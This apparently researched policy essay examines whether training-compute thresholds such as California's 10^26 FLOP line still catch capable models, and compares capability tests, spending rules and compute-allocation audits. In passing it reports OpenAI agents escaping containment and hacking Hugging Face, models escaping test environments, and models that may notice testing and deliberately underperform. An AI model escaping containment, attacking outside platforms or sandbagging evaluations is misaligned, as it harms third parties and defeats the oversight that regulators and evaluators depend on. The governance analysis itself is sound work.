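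A narrow count that excludes rollouts would also give developers an incentive to replace some of their updates with more sampling and stricter selection, because their reported compute would fall even if the model improved.

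## Do training-compute thresholds still reach the right models?

Training-compute thresholds reach the right models less reliably than when lawmakers chose them. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below the threshold of 10^26 FLOP in California and New York, and some of those models advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

A capable model can fall below a threshold for two unrelated reasons. Its developer may have left out compute that another developer would have counted, such as compute for rollouts or synthetic data. Or the model may be more capable than its compute would suggest, even with a complete count. Clearer counting rules help only when developers leave compute out, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that efficient models are the bigger problem.

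### Most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He wrote that some used far less, and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. He credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects AI to speed up the search for more of them. AI companies usually keep compute figures from their competitors, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them has a downside.

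*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed in a follow-up that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 FLOP, that Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less. If so, California's threshold still separates Anthropic's largest models from the rest.

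Several details of the accounting remain undisclosed:

- the total for any individual model
- whether "post-training" covers rollouts, including discarded ones, or only weight updates
- whether the total includes synthetic data and the forward passes of judge and teacher models
- whether a model that continues from an earlier one inherits the earlier model's compute
- the numerical precision of the operations

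Counting rollouts could be enough to put a model above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Suppose a developer reports 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with 4 × 10^25 for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning updates. If the developer trained on every token generated, rollouts would add 0.7 × 10^25 and the model would stay below the threshold. If it trained on only one token in ten, rollouts would add 6.7 × 10^25 and bring the total to about 1.3 × 10^26.

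Continued training could matter as much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, describes McCandlish's figure as the compute for a single training run. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI keep pre-training existing models and release successive versions. If the first run used 7 × 10^25 FLOP and two continuations used 2 × 10^25 each, no single run would reach 10^26, but the last model's training would total 1.1 × 10^26.

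Outsiders can't fill these gaps reliably. Nesov had estimated that the initial training of the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit precision. After the disclosure, he guessed that the models were smaller, had trained on fewer tokens per parameter and had used 16-bit numbers.

### Why compute and capability have come apart

A compute threshold relies on more training compute making a model better at predicting text, and on better prediction making the model more capable. Better algorithms have weakened the first relationship, and reinforcement learning has weakened the second.

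The best evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who with McCandlish was a lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper behind the factor of 6. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had suggested that labs set common limits based partly on *pre-training loss*, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen:

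loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

The table lists the figures that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts. The score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
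| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies evidently measured loss on different text, so losses can only be meaningfully compared within a company. GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher. On the original index, Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so the gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The three Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, but their scores differ by up to 10.5 points.

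Pre-training loss doesn't reflect these gains because it is measured before reinforcement learning starts. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's mathematics or coding. The nearly identical losses are also consistent with SemiAnalysis' statement that OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower, so a limit on loss could block GPT-4.5 and allow the more capable o3.

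A law that counts compute could in principle do better than one based on loss, because reinforcement learning adds to compute but isn't reflected in loss. But the early reasoning models needed little extra compute. If reinforcement learning for o1 had used 1% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, even an exact count would have risen by only 1%, while the score rose by 15.5 points. The 1% is hypothetical, but Ho and Berg concluded in a report for Epoch AI that o1 didn't need much more training compute than its predecessor. The count becomes more informative as reinforcement learning uses more compute. If it uses as much as pre-training, leaving out either stage halves the total.

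Better algorithms affect thresholds differently, because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, growth in capabilities index scores did not speed up as much, so a given improvement in loss does not correspond to a fixed gain in capability either.

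Kaplan concludes that total training compute is now a much poorer guide to capability than pre-training loss, even though loss has flaws. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a single run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The broader EU definition counts synthetic data and reinforcement learning towards a model's training total, so part of Kaplan's contrast may depend on how Anthropic counts training compute.

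### The Hugging Face incident and California's review

In 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California’s AI safety law.

A reporting threshold could be based on the size of the model or the severity of the harm. According to IT之家, McCandlish wrote that the incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on the 10^26 threshold. If he is right, counting more of the model's compute might have brought it under the rules, provided enough had gone into uncounted rollouts or data. If the harm was too slight to qualify, counting more compute would not have made the incident reportable.

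California published a review of its AI safety rules, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that November. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with four outside experts and the state's emergency office. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the review's main recommendations and cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incidents, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency or cap the use of AI to develop its successors.

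If the baseline standards really apply to all AI companies, they apply whether or not a model is above the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Wider incident reporting would also help if severity was the obstacle in the Hugging Face case.

The review's recommendations would reverse some of the choices legislators made in writing SB 53. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by excluding foundation models below the compute threshold, dropping a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation. Without that power, changing the 10^26 threshold would probably require new legislation.

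### Keeping the threshold and counting more

The case for compute thresholds has always been that they are easy to apply and can be used early. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, and a regulator can compare that figure with the developer's chips without testing any model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this suited the period when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pre-training. Larger runs needed more chips and energy, which are scarce enough for governments to track, and scaling laws roughly predicted the results. Thresholds also don't have to be precise if they serve only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler proposed.

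On this view, the right response to Kaplan's figures is to count reinforcement learning and synthetic data in full. Counting only pre-training would also create a bad incentive. Kaplan warns that a cap on pre-training would push labs towards smaller base models with very intensive reinforcement learning, which could amplify any mistake in how they reward the model. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also points out in its post that labs could use the time under a cap to find better training methods.

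Kaplan's evidence on the risk is thin. Anthropic post-trained four models together and scored their misbehaviour in automated audits. The score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest base model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which had the strongest. But Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. A legal threshold is also milder than a cap, because it adds duties and doesn't forbid training.

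Counting more compute may not raise the totals enough for thresholds to keep reaching the right models. For the imaginary company with 100 units of GPU-hours, adding rollouts and synthetic data raises the FLOP total for pre-training and updates by 38%. The increase is larger for developers that discard most of their samples, but more efficient algorithms can outweigh it. Nesov guesses that with methods introduced in 2026, each FLOP achieves as much as about three did before. A model like Fable 5 that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods would then take about 10^26 with the new ones.

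The wider count is also harder to check, because rollouts can run on rented machines in many places. A regulator who wants to count the rollouts has to rely on the developer's logs.

A first filter should err towards selecting too many models, because a closer look will clear the harmless ones, but nobody will look again at dangerous ones it misses. This is why backslashN considers the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 3,200 could perform 10^25. The smaller cluster would be much easier to hide. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require, which could still be 10^26 FLOP or more.

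Defenders of thresholds can answer that no other measure is available before a model exists. Thresholds would miss fewer models if lawmakers lowered them as algorithms improved.

### Lowering the line to 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its threshold of 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers' models. The lower threshold would make some counting disputes irrelevant. For example, the model discussed earlier exceeds 10^25 FLOP whether its total is 6 × 10^25 or 1.3 × 10^26. American law would also use the same number as the EU, though not necessarily the same counting rules.

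McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their figures, so more of its models would fall between the old threshold and the new one.

David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, opposes the lower line, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his objection. Leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, so a line at 10^25 would apply rules meant for advanced AI to models with a hundredth of the compute. Smaller firms and independent developers would face the same kinds of expense as the leading labs with less money to cover them, which would favour established companies. Anthropic is one of these, so it could gain from a rule that costs it more in total but hurts its smaller competitors more.

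Sacks's figure of 10^27 is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's. Most Claude models of 2026 are less than ten times above the proposed line, if they are above it at all. Both could be right if other labs use much more compute than Anthropic or count it more broadly. Sacks's figure may also fit the next generation better. Nesov expects about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP for the large model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

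Very small developers are unlikely to reach 10^25 by accident. At the speed and price that DeepSeek reported for V3, a pre-training run of that size would take about 8 million GPU-hours and cost $16 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist could not. As described, Anthropic's proposal also applies only to large developers. SB 53 already sets a $500 million revenue threshold for its "large frontier developer" category, and a similar threshold could exempt the firms that Sacks worries about. A revenue threshold would not help a fast-growing start-up, or answer the complaint that less capable models don't need these rules.

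A compute threshold that is lowered once will still become outdated. If algorithms made training three times as efficient every year, a tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress. If the threshold were set by statute, legislators would have to lower it again every few years, and each time more small developers would come close to it.

### Testing what models can do

Capability tests avoid the question of what counts as training. o3 scores 149 whether OpenAI books its rollouts as training or inference, and a small model taught by a powerful one is scored on its own answers. Tests can also examine the dangers that lawmakers care about. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes simulations of whole threat scenarios. In one test design for biological-weapons risk, novices attempt a core sequence of steps with or without a model, and evaluators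 measure how much more often those with the model succeed.

Kaplan also considers test scores harder to manipulate than loss. A developer could make its pre-training loss look worse by changing the final stage of training or adding a second training objective, and still get an equally good product after reinforcement learning. It could make a broad capability score look worse only by selling a weaker product or lying about the results.

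However, a test needs a finished or nearly finished model, so regulators can't use it to decide which planned runs to watch. Even testing before release may come late. In November 2026, Anthropic was already using its strongest internal model, which scored 186.3, about 7 points more than its best released model. Kaplan proposes that outside evaluators work inside the labs with access similar to that of staff, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow.

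A law that set a threshold in index points would have to specify the settings, tools and reasoning budget for the tests, and developers could dispute these choices just as they dispute which forward passes to count. In Kaplan's comparison, for example, Anthropic ran its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one. This difference could account for part of Fable 5.2's 3-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra.

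The benchmarks are also becoming less useful. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays below some upper bound. A test on which every model does well can't provide such a bound. One suggestion in the essay is to test models on unsolved problems, such as those in the FrontierMath collection. Success would reveal a great deal about a model's mathematical ability, but failure would be little evidence of whether it could attack a computer network.

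The shortage of hard tests matters less if the law uses tests to impose duties than if it uses them to lift duties. If a model completes a dangerous task, it needs safeguards, even if every other model can do the task too. Exempting a model requires evidence that it can't do the task, which is much harder to get, especially if the model detects that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms.

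Kaplan would combine several measures: pre-training loss as an early warning, a general capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would suit a few leading labs, but a regulator would still need a simple rule for deciding which other developers must run the tests.

### Regulating developers by size or spending

One such rule would apply to companies instead of models. If advances depend on experiments, data and reinforcement learning more than on one huge training run, a company's research budget may be a better sign of what it can build than the FLOP total of any single model. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up less than a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

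A spending rule also avoids much of the classification problem. Rollouts, updates, synthetic data and experiments normally count as research spending, so moving compute between them leaves the total unchanged. If a company buys training text from a supplier, the purchase appears in its accounts even though the company doesn't know how much compute the supplier used. The rule would also apply before a new model is finished, and to models the company uses only internally.

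A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists several measures of this kind:

- a market valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research and development spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products
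- training compute above 10^26 operations, or another figure set by a commission
- more than 500 employees working on AI

A spending rule would miss a small company with a dangerous model. At $2 per GPU-hour, the published costs of DeepSeek-V3 and R1 add up to less than $6 million. DeepSeek's total research spending was certainly higher, but a company that starts from someone else's open model could spend far less than $500 million and still produce a capable system. A spending rule would also cover large companies whose AI products are harmless, and it would overlook training data generated on idle serving chips because generating it adds almost nothing to a company's spending.

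The initiative avoids covering harmless products by requiring capability as well as size, but it still leaves out small companies with capable models. A law could instead apply to any developer that is large *or* has a model above a certain score, though this would require testing many more models. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of which companies to cover as one of the design decisions that will shape the law's effect for years.

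### Capability that users add after training

Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* raises a problem that would remain even if training compute perfectly predicted a model's abilities at release. Users can get better results from the same weights by letting the model reason for longer, as OpenAI's chart for o1 showed, or make more attempts. A model just below a threshold could therefore outperform one above it if its user used more inference compute on each task. The lower model's legal status would stay the same, because the developer fixed its training total before anyone knew how much inference users would buy.

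Counting rollouts as training compute doesn't address this. The extra reasoning a customer buys doesn't change the model, so no purpose-based definition of training would include it.

Heavy compute use at inference limits the danger somewhat, because a user who needs 100 times more compute per task can complete only a hundredth as many tasks with the same chips. Evaluators can also test a model with ample inference compute before release to measure how much it improves. And if Epoch AI is right that some tasks need more reinforcement learning however much inference compute is available, training compute still limits what users can do by adding more of it at inference.

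These points are weakest where one success is enough. An attacker looking for a single flaw in a company's network doesn't care that each attempt is expensive, and may have a larger budget than the evaluator did. Inference also gets cheaper over time, so the amount used in a generously funded test in 2026 may be ordinary two years later.

Rules for whoever runs the model would address Ord's concern more directly. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains that laws differ on whom they cover. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place obligations only on developers, while SB 1047, the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed, would also have covered compute providers and auditors. A compute provider can see when a customer uses a large number of chips, but may not know whether the chips are running one dangerous task or a million harmless ones.

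### What better counts would settle

The table shows which disputes would end if every developer published an exact compute total for each model, using the EU's broader definition and the same precision.

| Question | Would exact totals answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is a particular model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP? | Yes |
| Do leading models use closer to 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP? | Yes |
| Would a 10^25 line burden small firms? | In part. Totals show which firms it covers, but not what compliance costs them |
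| Did SB 53's compute line exclude the model in the Hugging Face incident? | Yes, apart from differences between Californian and EU counting |
| How capable is a small model that learned from a large one? | No |
| How much compute does a dangerous model need? | No, and the amount falls as algorithms improve |
| How much more can a user get from a model with extra inference? | No |

Exact compute totals, combined with test scores, would let regulators measure how quickly the compute needed for a given score is falling. If a new model matched last year's score with a third of the compute, the threshold would have to fall to a third of its value to keep covering models of that capability. A legislature that wanted to make this adjustment now would have to guess the rate, because developers publish scores for nearly every model but compute totals for very few.

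## What records would let an outsider check the count?

An outsider would need records of why each job ran and what happened to its output. Generating a rollout can use the same hardware, model and software as answering a customer, so the two jobs may differ only in where the text goes next.

### What the chips reveal

NVIDIA (2026) describes using Dynamo, its software for distributing requests among machines that run a model, to generate rollouts. The reinforcement learning software sends a request, Dynamo routes it to a machine, and an inference engine generates the text. Scoring the text and deciding whether to train on it happen elsewhere, so the serving software's logs may contain only a request and a reply.

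An outside measurement can distinguish some kinds of work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU and fitted a statistical model to periods when it was idle or running inference. The model then flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which the GPU was training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, though a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

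Kimpson's method sorts work by operation, so it would probably classify rollouts as permitted inference. It could help check a claim that certain chips never update weights, but it can't establish that those chips never help train a model.

### Following the text

A record that traces data back to its origin is called a *provenance* record. To settle whether generated text counts as training, it would need to include:

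- the model, and the version of its weights, that wrote the text
- the number of tokens read and written, including discarded ones
- who or what requested the text, and for what purpose
- the datasets that include it
- the training runs that used those datasets

Developers already keep part of this record for rollouts. Asynchronous training corrects for outdated samples using the probability recorded for each token when the model generated it (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*).

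The use of customer conversations and synthetic data can change after the model writes them, so the developer has to keep two records. It records the job when the model writes the text, and if it later trains on that text, it adds a link back to the job. With both records, an outsider could apply full, shared or marginal attribution without asking the developer to choose one.

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders could verify, now or soon, whether compute is used for training or inference and where training data came from. Inconsistent bookkeeping is a more basic obstacle. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that without a standard for compute accounting, records can differ even between divisions of one large company.

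### Dean and Larsen's proposal

The most detailed published scheme comes from Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project. They want AI companies to slow down by moving compute away from research that makes AI more capable. To show that they had done so, companies would log all their work in GPU-hours, classify it, publish the totals and have an independent auditor check them.

Each log entry would give the type of chip and the time of use. The other fields depend on the kind of work.

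| Work | Other information in the log | Records whether output feeds into training? |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner, code, datasets, the jobs and agents it started, the agent that started it | No |
| Answers to customers | Account, model, tokens | Yes |
| Internal inference | Account, model, tokens, research jobs it launched | Yes |
| Monitoring | Owner, model, tokens, the work it monitors | No |

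The log would also keep transcripts of inference, except where the company has agreed not to retain them.

Dean and Larsen classify rollouts, evaluations and internal agents as internal inference. That is correct by the engineer's definition, but it puts the work whose classification matters most into one category. The field for training use could separate that work again. In the earlier ledger of 100 units, internal inference would come to 37 units if it included synthetic data, and the field would mark 23 of them as producing training samples.

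The company would next convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours. It would also use both AI classifiers and people to sort the work by its effect. Anything that makes AI more capable counts as *capabilities* work, even if it also improves safety. This includes training, generating or filtering data, experiments with algorithms, and internal inference that supports any of these.

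Dean and Larsen acknowledge that the boundary between capabilities and non-capabilities research is hard to define. Their general rule covers work with any positive effect on capabilities, but their definition of non-capabilities research allows a minimal effect. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to follow instructions more reliably could therefore fall on either side.

They illustrate the result with an invented allocation:

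| Category | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers, output not trained on | 19% |
| Serving customers, output later trained on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2% as part of the 19% in their captions, but the shares add up to 100% only if the two are separate. They also give 66% for capabilities, which is the 64% plus the 2%, so they count an answer as capabilities work if the company later trains on it.

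The published categories don't show how much of the 64% is rollouts. To compare the 64% with another company's inference share, a reader would also need the internal-inference entries, split by whether their output fed into training.

### Publication and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the allocation every two weeks, along with the method, the chip conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. The company would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects it had classified as non-capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. If a tenth of that compute were misclassified, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, compared with 45% if a fiftieth were misclassified. Readers would still have to recognise the mistake from a short description.

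The disclosure could first appear in the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires. The law already combines company disclosure with government powers to verify it, according to *Trust but Verify*. Dean and Larsen would later move the disclosure to financial reports or another channel with stronger penalties for false statements.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see was used as claimed and that the company has no other compute. The second check requires an inventory. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million GPU-hours available in two weeks, and its log has to account for all of them, which is one reason to record idle time.

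Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. This estimate is for a proposed system, and it depends on the extra measures working as intended and on companies giving auditors the necessary access. In their summary, Dean and Larsen say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

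The effect of the 6% error also depends on what it is a share of. Dean and Larsen discuss a 15% cap on capabilities work. If the error were six percentage points of all compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it were 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be at most 15.9%.

Auditors might also need to check work without seeing trade secrets or customers' conversations. More than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this problem in May 2026, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). An auditor could rerun a small random sample of the work and compare the results. Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs.

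Reruns are easier to interpret if the same calculation always gives the same numbers, but different software often gives different ones. Shen and colleagues report that for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the inference engine vLLM and the training software now produce identical probabilities for every generated token, though this lowers generation speed by 8.7%. They did this to make training more stable, but exact agreement could also help auditors, because a successful rerun would confirm which model wrote the text. The auditor would still need the provenance record to find out whether anyone trained on it.

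In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, considers these technical tools not ready to deploy. For now, an audit would have to rely largely on company logs, interviews and inspections.

### A model's total and a company's allocation

The EU's estimate counts the FLOP used to develop one model towards a fixed threshold, and leaves out most failed experiments. Dean and Larsen's disclosure covers two weeks at one company and counts GPU-hours as a share of everything the company runs, so it includes failed experiments.

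| Question | EU estimate for a model | Dean and Larsen's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model above 10^25 FLOP? | Yes, within the margin of error | No |
| What share of a company's compute makes AI more capable? | No | Yes |
| Is the company moving compute from customers to research? | No | Yes, over several reports |
| How much did failed experiments use? | No | Only as part of research |
| How much of this model's total came from rollouts? | Only if the developer itemises it | No |
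| Did customers' conversations help to train this model? | Only if the developer itemises it | No, it gives a share for the whole company |

Neither figure can be calculated from the other. Suppose the company with 100,000 chips uses H100s and spends 64% of its GPU-hours on capabilities work. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in two weeks, three times the EU threshold of 10^25. If the company divided the work among hundreds of experiments, no model would come close to the threshold. The compute for a model that took six months to train would be spread over 13 reports, none of which would give the model's total.

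A company could calculate both figures from the underlying logs. Inference entries contain the model and the number of tokens, so if the company knows the model's active parameter count, N, it can calculate the FLOP as 2N per token. To get a model's total, it would add up the compute from the jobs that updated the model's weights and the jobs that generated its private training data. It would need the links between datasets and jobs to find the jobs that generated the data, because some of the data may be years older than the model.

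Company-level records suit rules about how a company uses its compute, such as a cap like Dean and Larsen's or a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a deployment lag as a requirement to do AI research only with models at least a set number of months old. To check a lag, the auditor would look at which model each internal agent used. Rollouts complicate a lag rule because reinforcement learning normally has to run the newest version of the model to train it.

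### Rules that restrict training but allow inference

Some proposals for slowing AI development would stop or limit training while companies continue to serve customers. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two ways to check compliance. *Inference-only verification* establishes that chips run only inference, and only with permitted models. *Training verification* allows some training and checks that it stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Lui considers training verification more technically demanding but warns against concentrating nearly all effort on inference-only verification.

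A ban on training needs a rule for sample generation. If the ban defines training by the operation performed, companies can keep generating training data with permitted models and will still have that data when the ban ends. A ban that defines training by purpose would cover this work, but inspectors would need to know what the generated text was for.

Whether rollouts count as training compute changes how much reinforcement learning a FLOP limit allows. If a developer trains on a tenth of the tokens it generates, updates account for 23% of the run's FLOP, so a limit that counted only updates would permit more than four times as much reinforcement learning as the same limit with rollouts included.

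### Nvidia's H20

The 2025 US debate over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China under US export controls, raised the same problem for hardware. The controls limited processing power, the main requirement for pre-training. The H20 has little processing power but fast memory. Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that its memory reads 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.4 for the H100, which Nvidia could not sell to China. He puts the H20's peak generation speed 20% above the H100's for small batches.

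That advantage is about what the memory figures imply, since 4 is 18% more than 3.4. Large batches are different because the H20 has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, a later chip that does arithmetic about as fast as the H100. By Erdil's formula, arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch of about 40 texts on an H20 and about 300 on an H100. The H20 is therefore better suited to long rollouts, where memory remains the limit for longer, than to producing short texts in bulk.

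*The H20 Problem*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that the export controls dated from a time when inference played little part in developing frontier models. Developers now use inference chips to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning. Since rollouts can take most of the GPU-hours in a reinforcement learning run, a chip that is poor at updating weights can still do much of the computation. The Decoder reports that twenty people, including former security officials, argued in an open letter to the US Commerce Department that the H20 chip was greatly speeding up Chinese work on frontier AI.

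The case for allowing H20 chip sales to China relied partly on the distinction between training and inference. Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* presents, without fully endorsing, the argument that banning inference chips would break with established policy, shift that policy's focus to limiting the use of AI in China, and risk provoking the Chinese government. The argument is weaker the more buyers use the chips to generate training data. It is hard to know how much they do this because the exporter has no log of how a chip is used after the sale.

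Kahn (2025) reports in *Trump’s restrictions on Nvidia’s China sales may not be enough* that the US government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 and that Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge. IFP says the government relied on a rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. IFP calculated that a cluster would exceed the rule's limit with more than about 2,700 H20s, whereas Chinese companies had ordered 1.3 million. The rule depends on a cluster's capacity, so the government didn't have to show whether the chips would train models or serve customers.

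The restriction lasted about three months. The government told Nvidia in July that it could resume shipments (Becher, *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*), and President Trump later approved H200 sales as well (Council on Foreign Relations, *China's AI Chip Deficit*). IFP had proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export limits, which would cover chips suited to generation however buyers described their work. It would also restrict chips used only to answer customers' queries.
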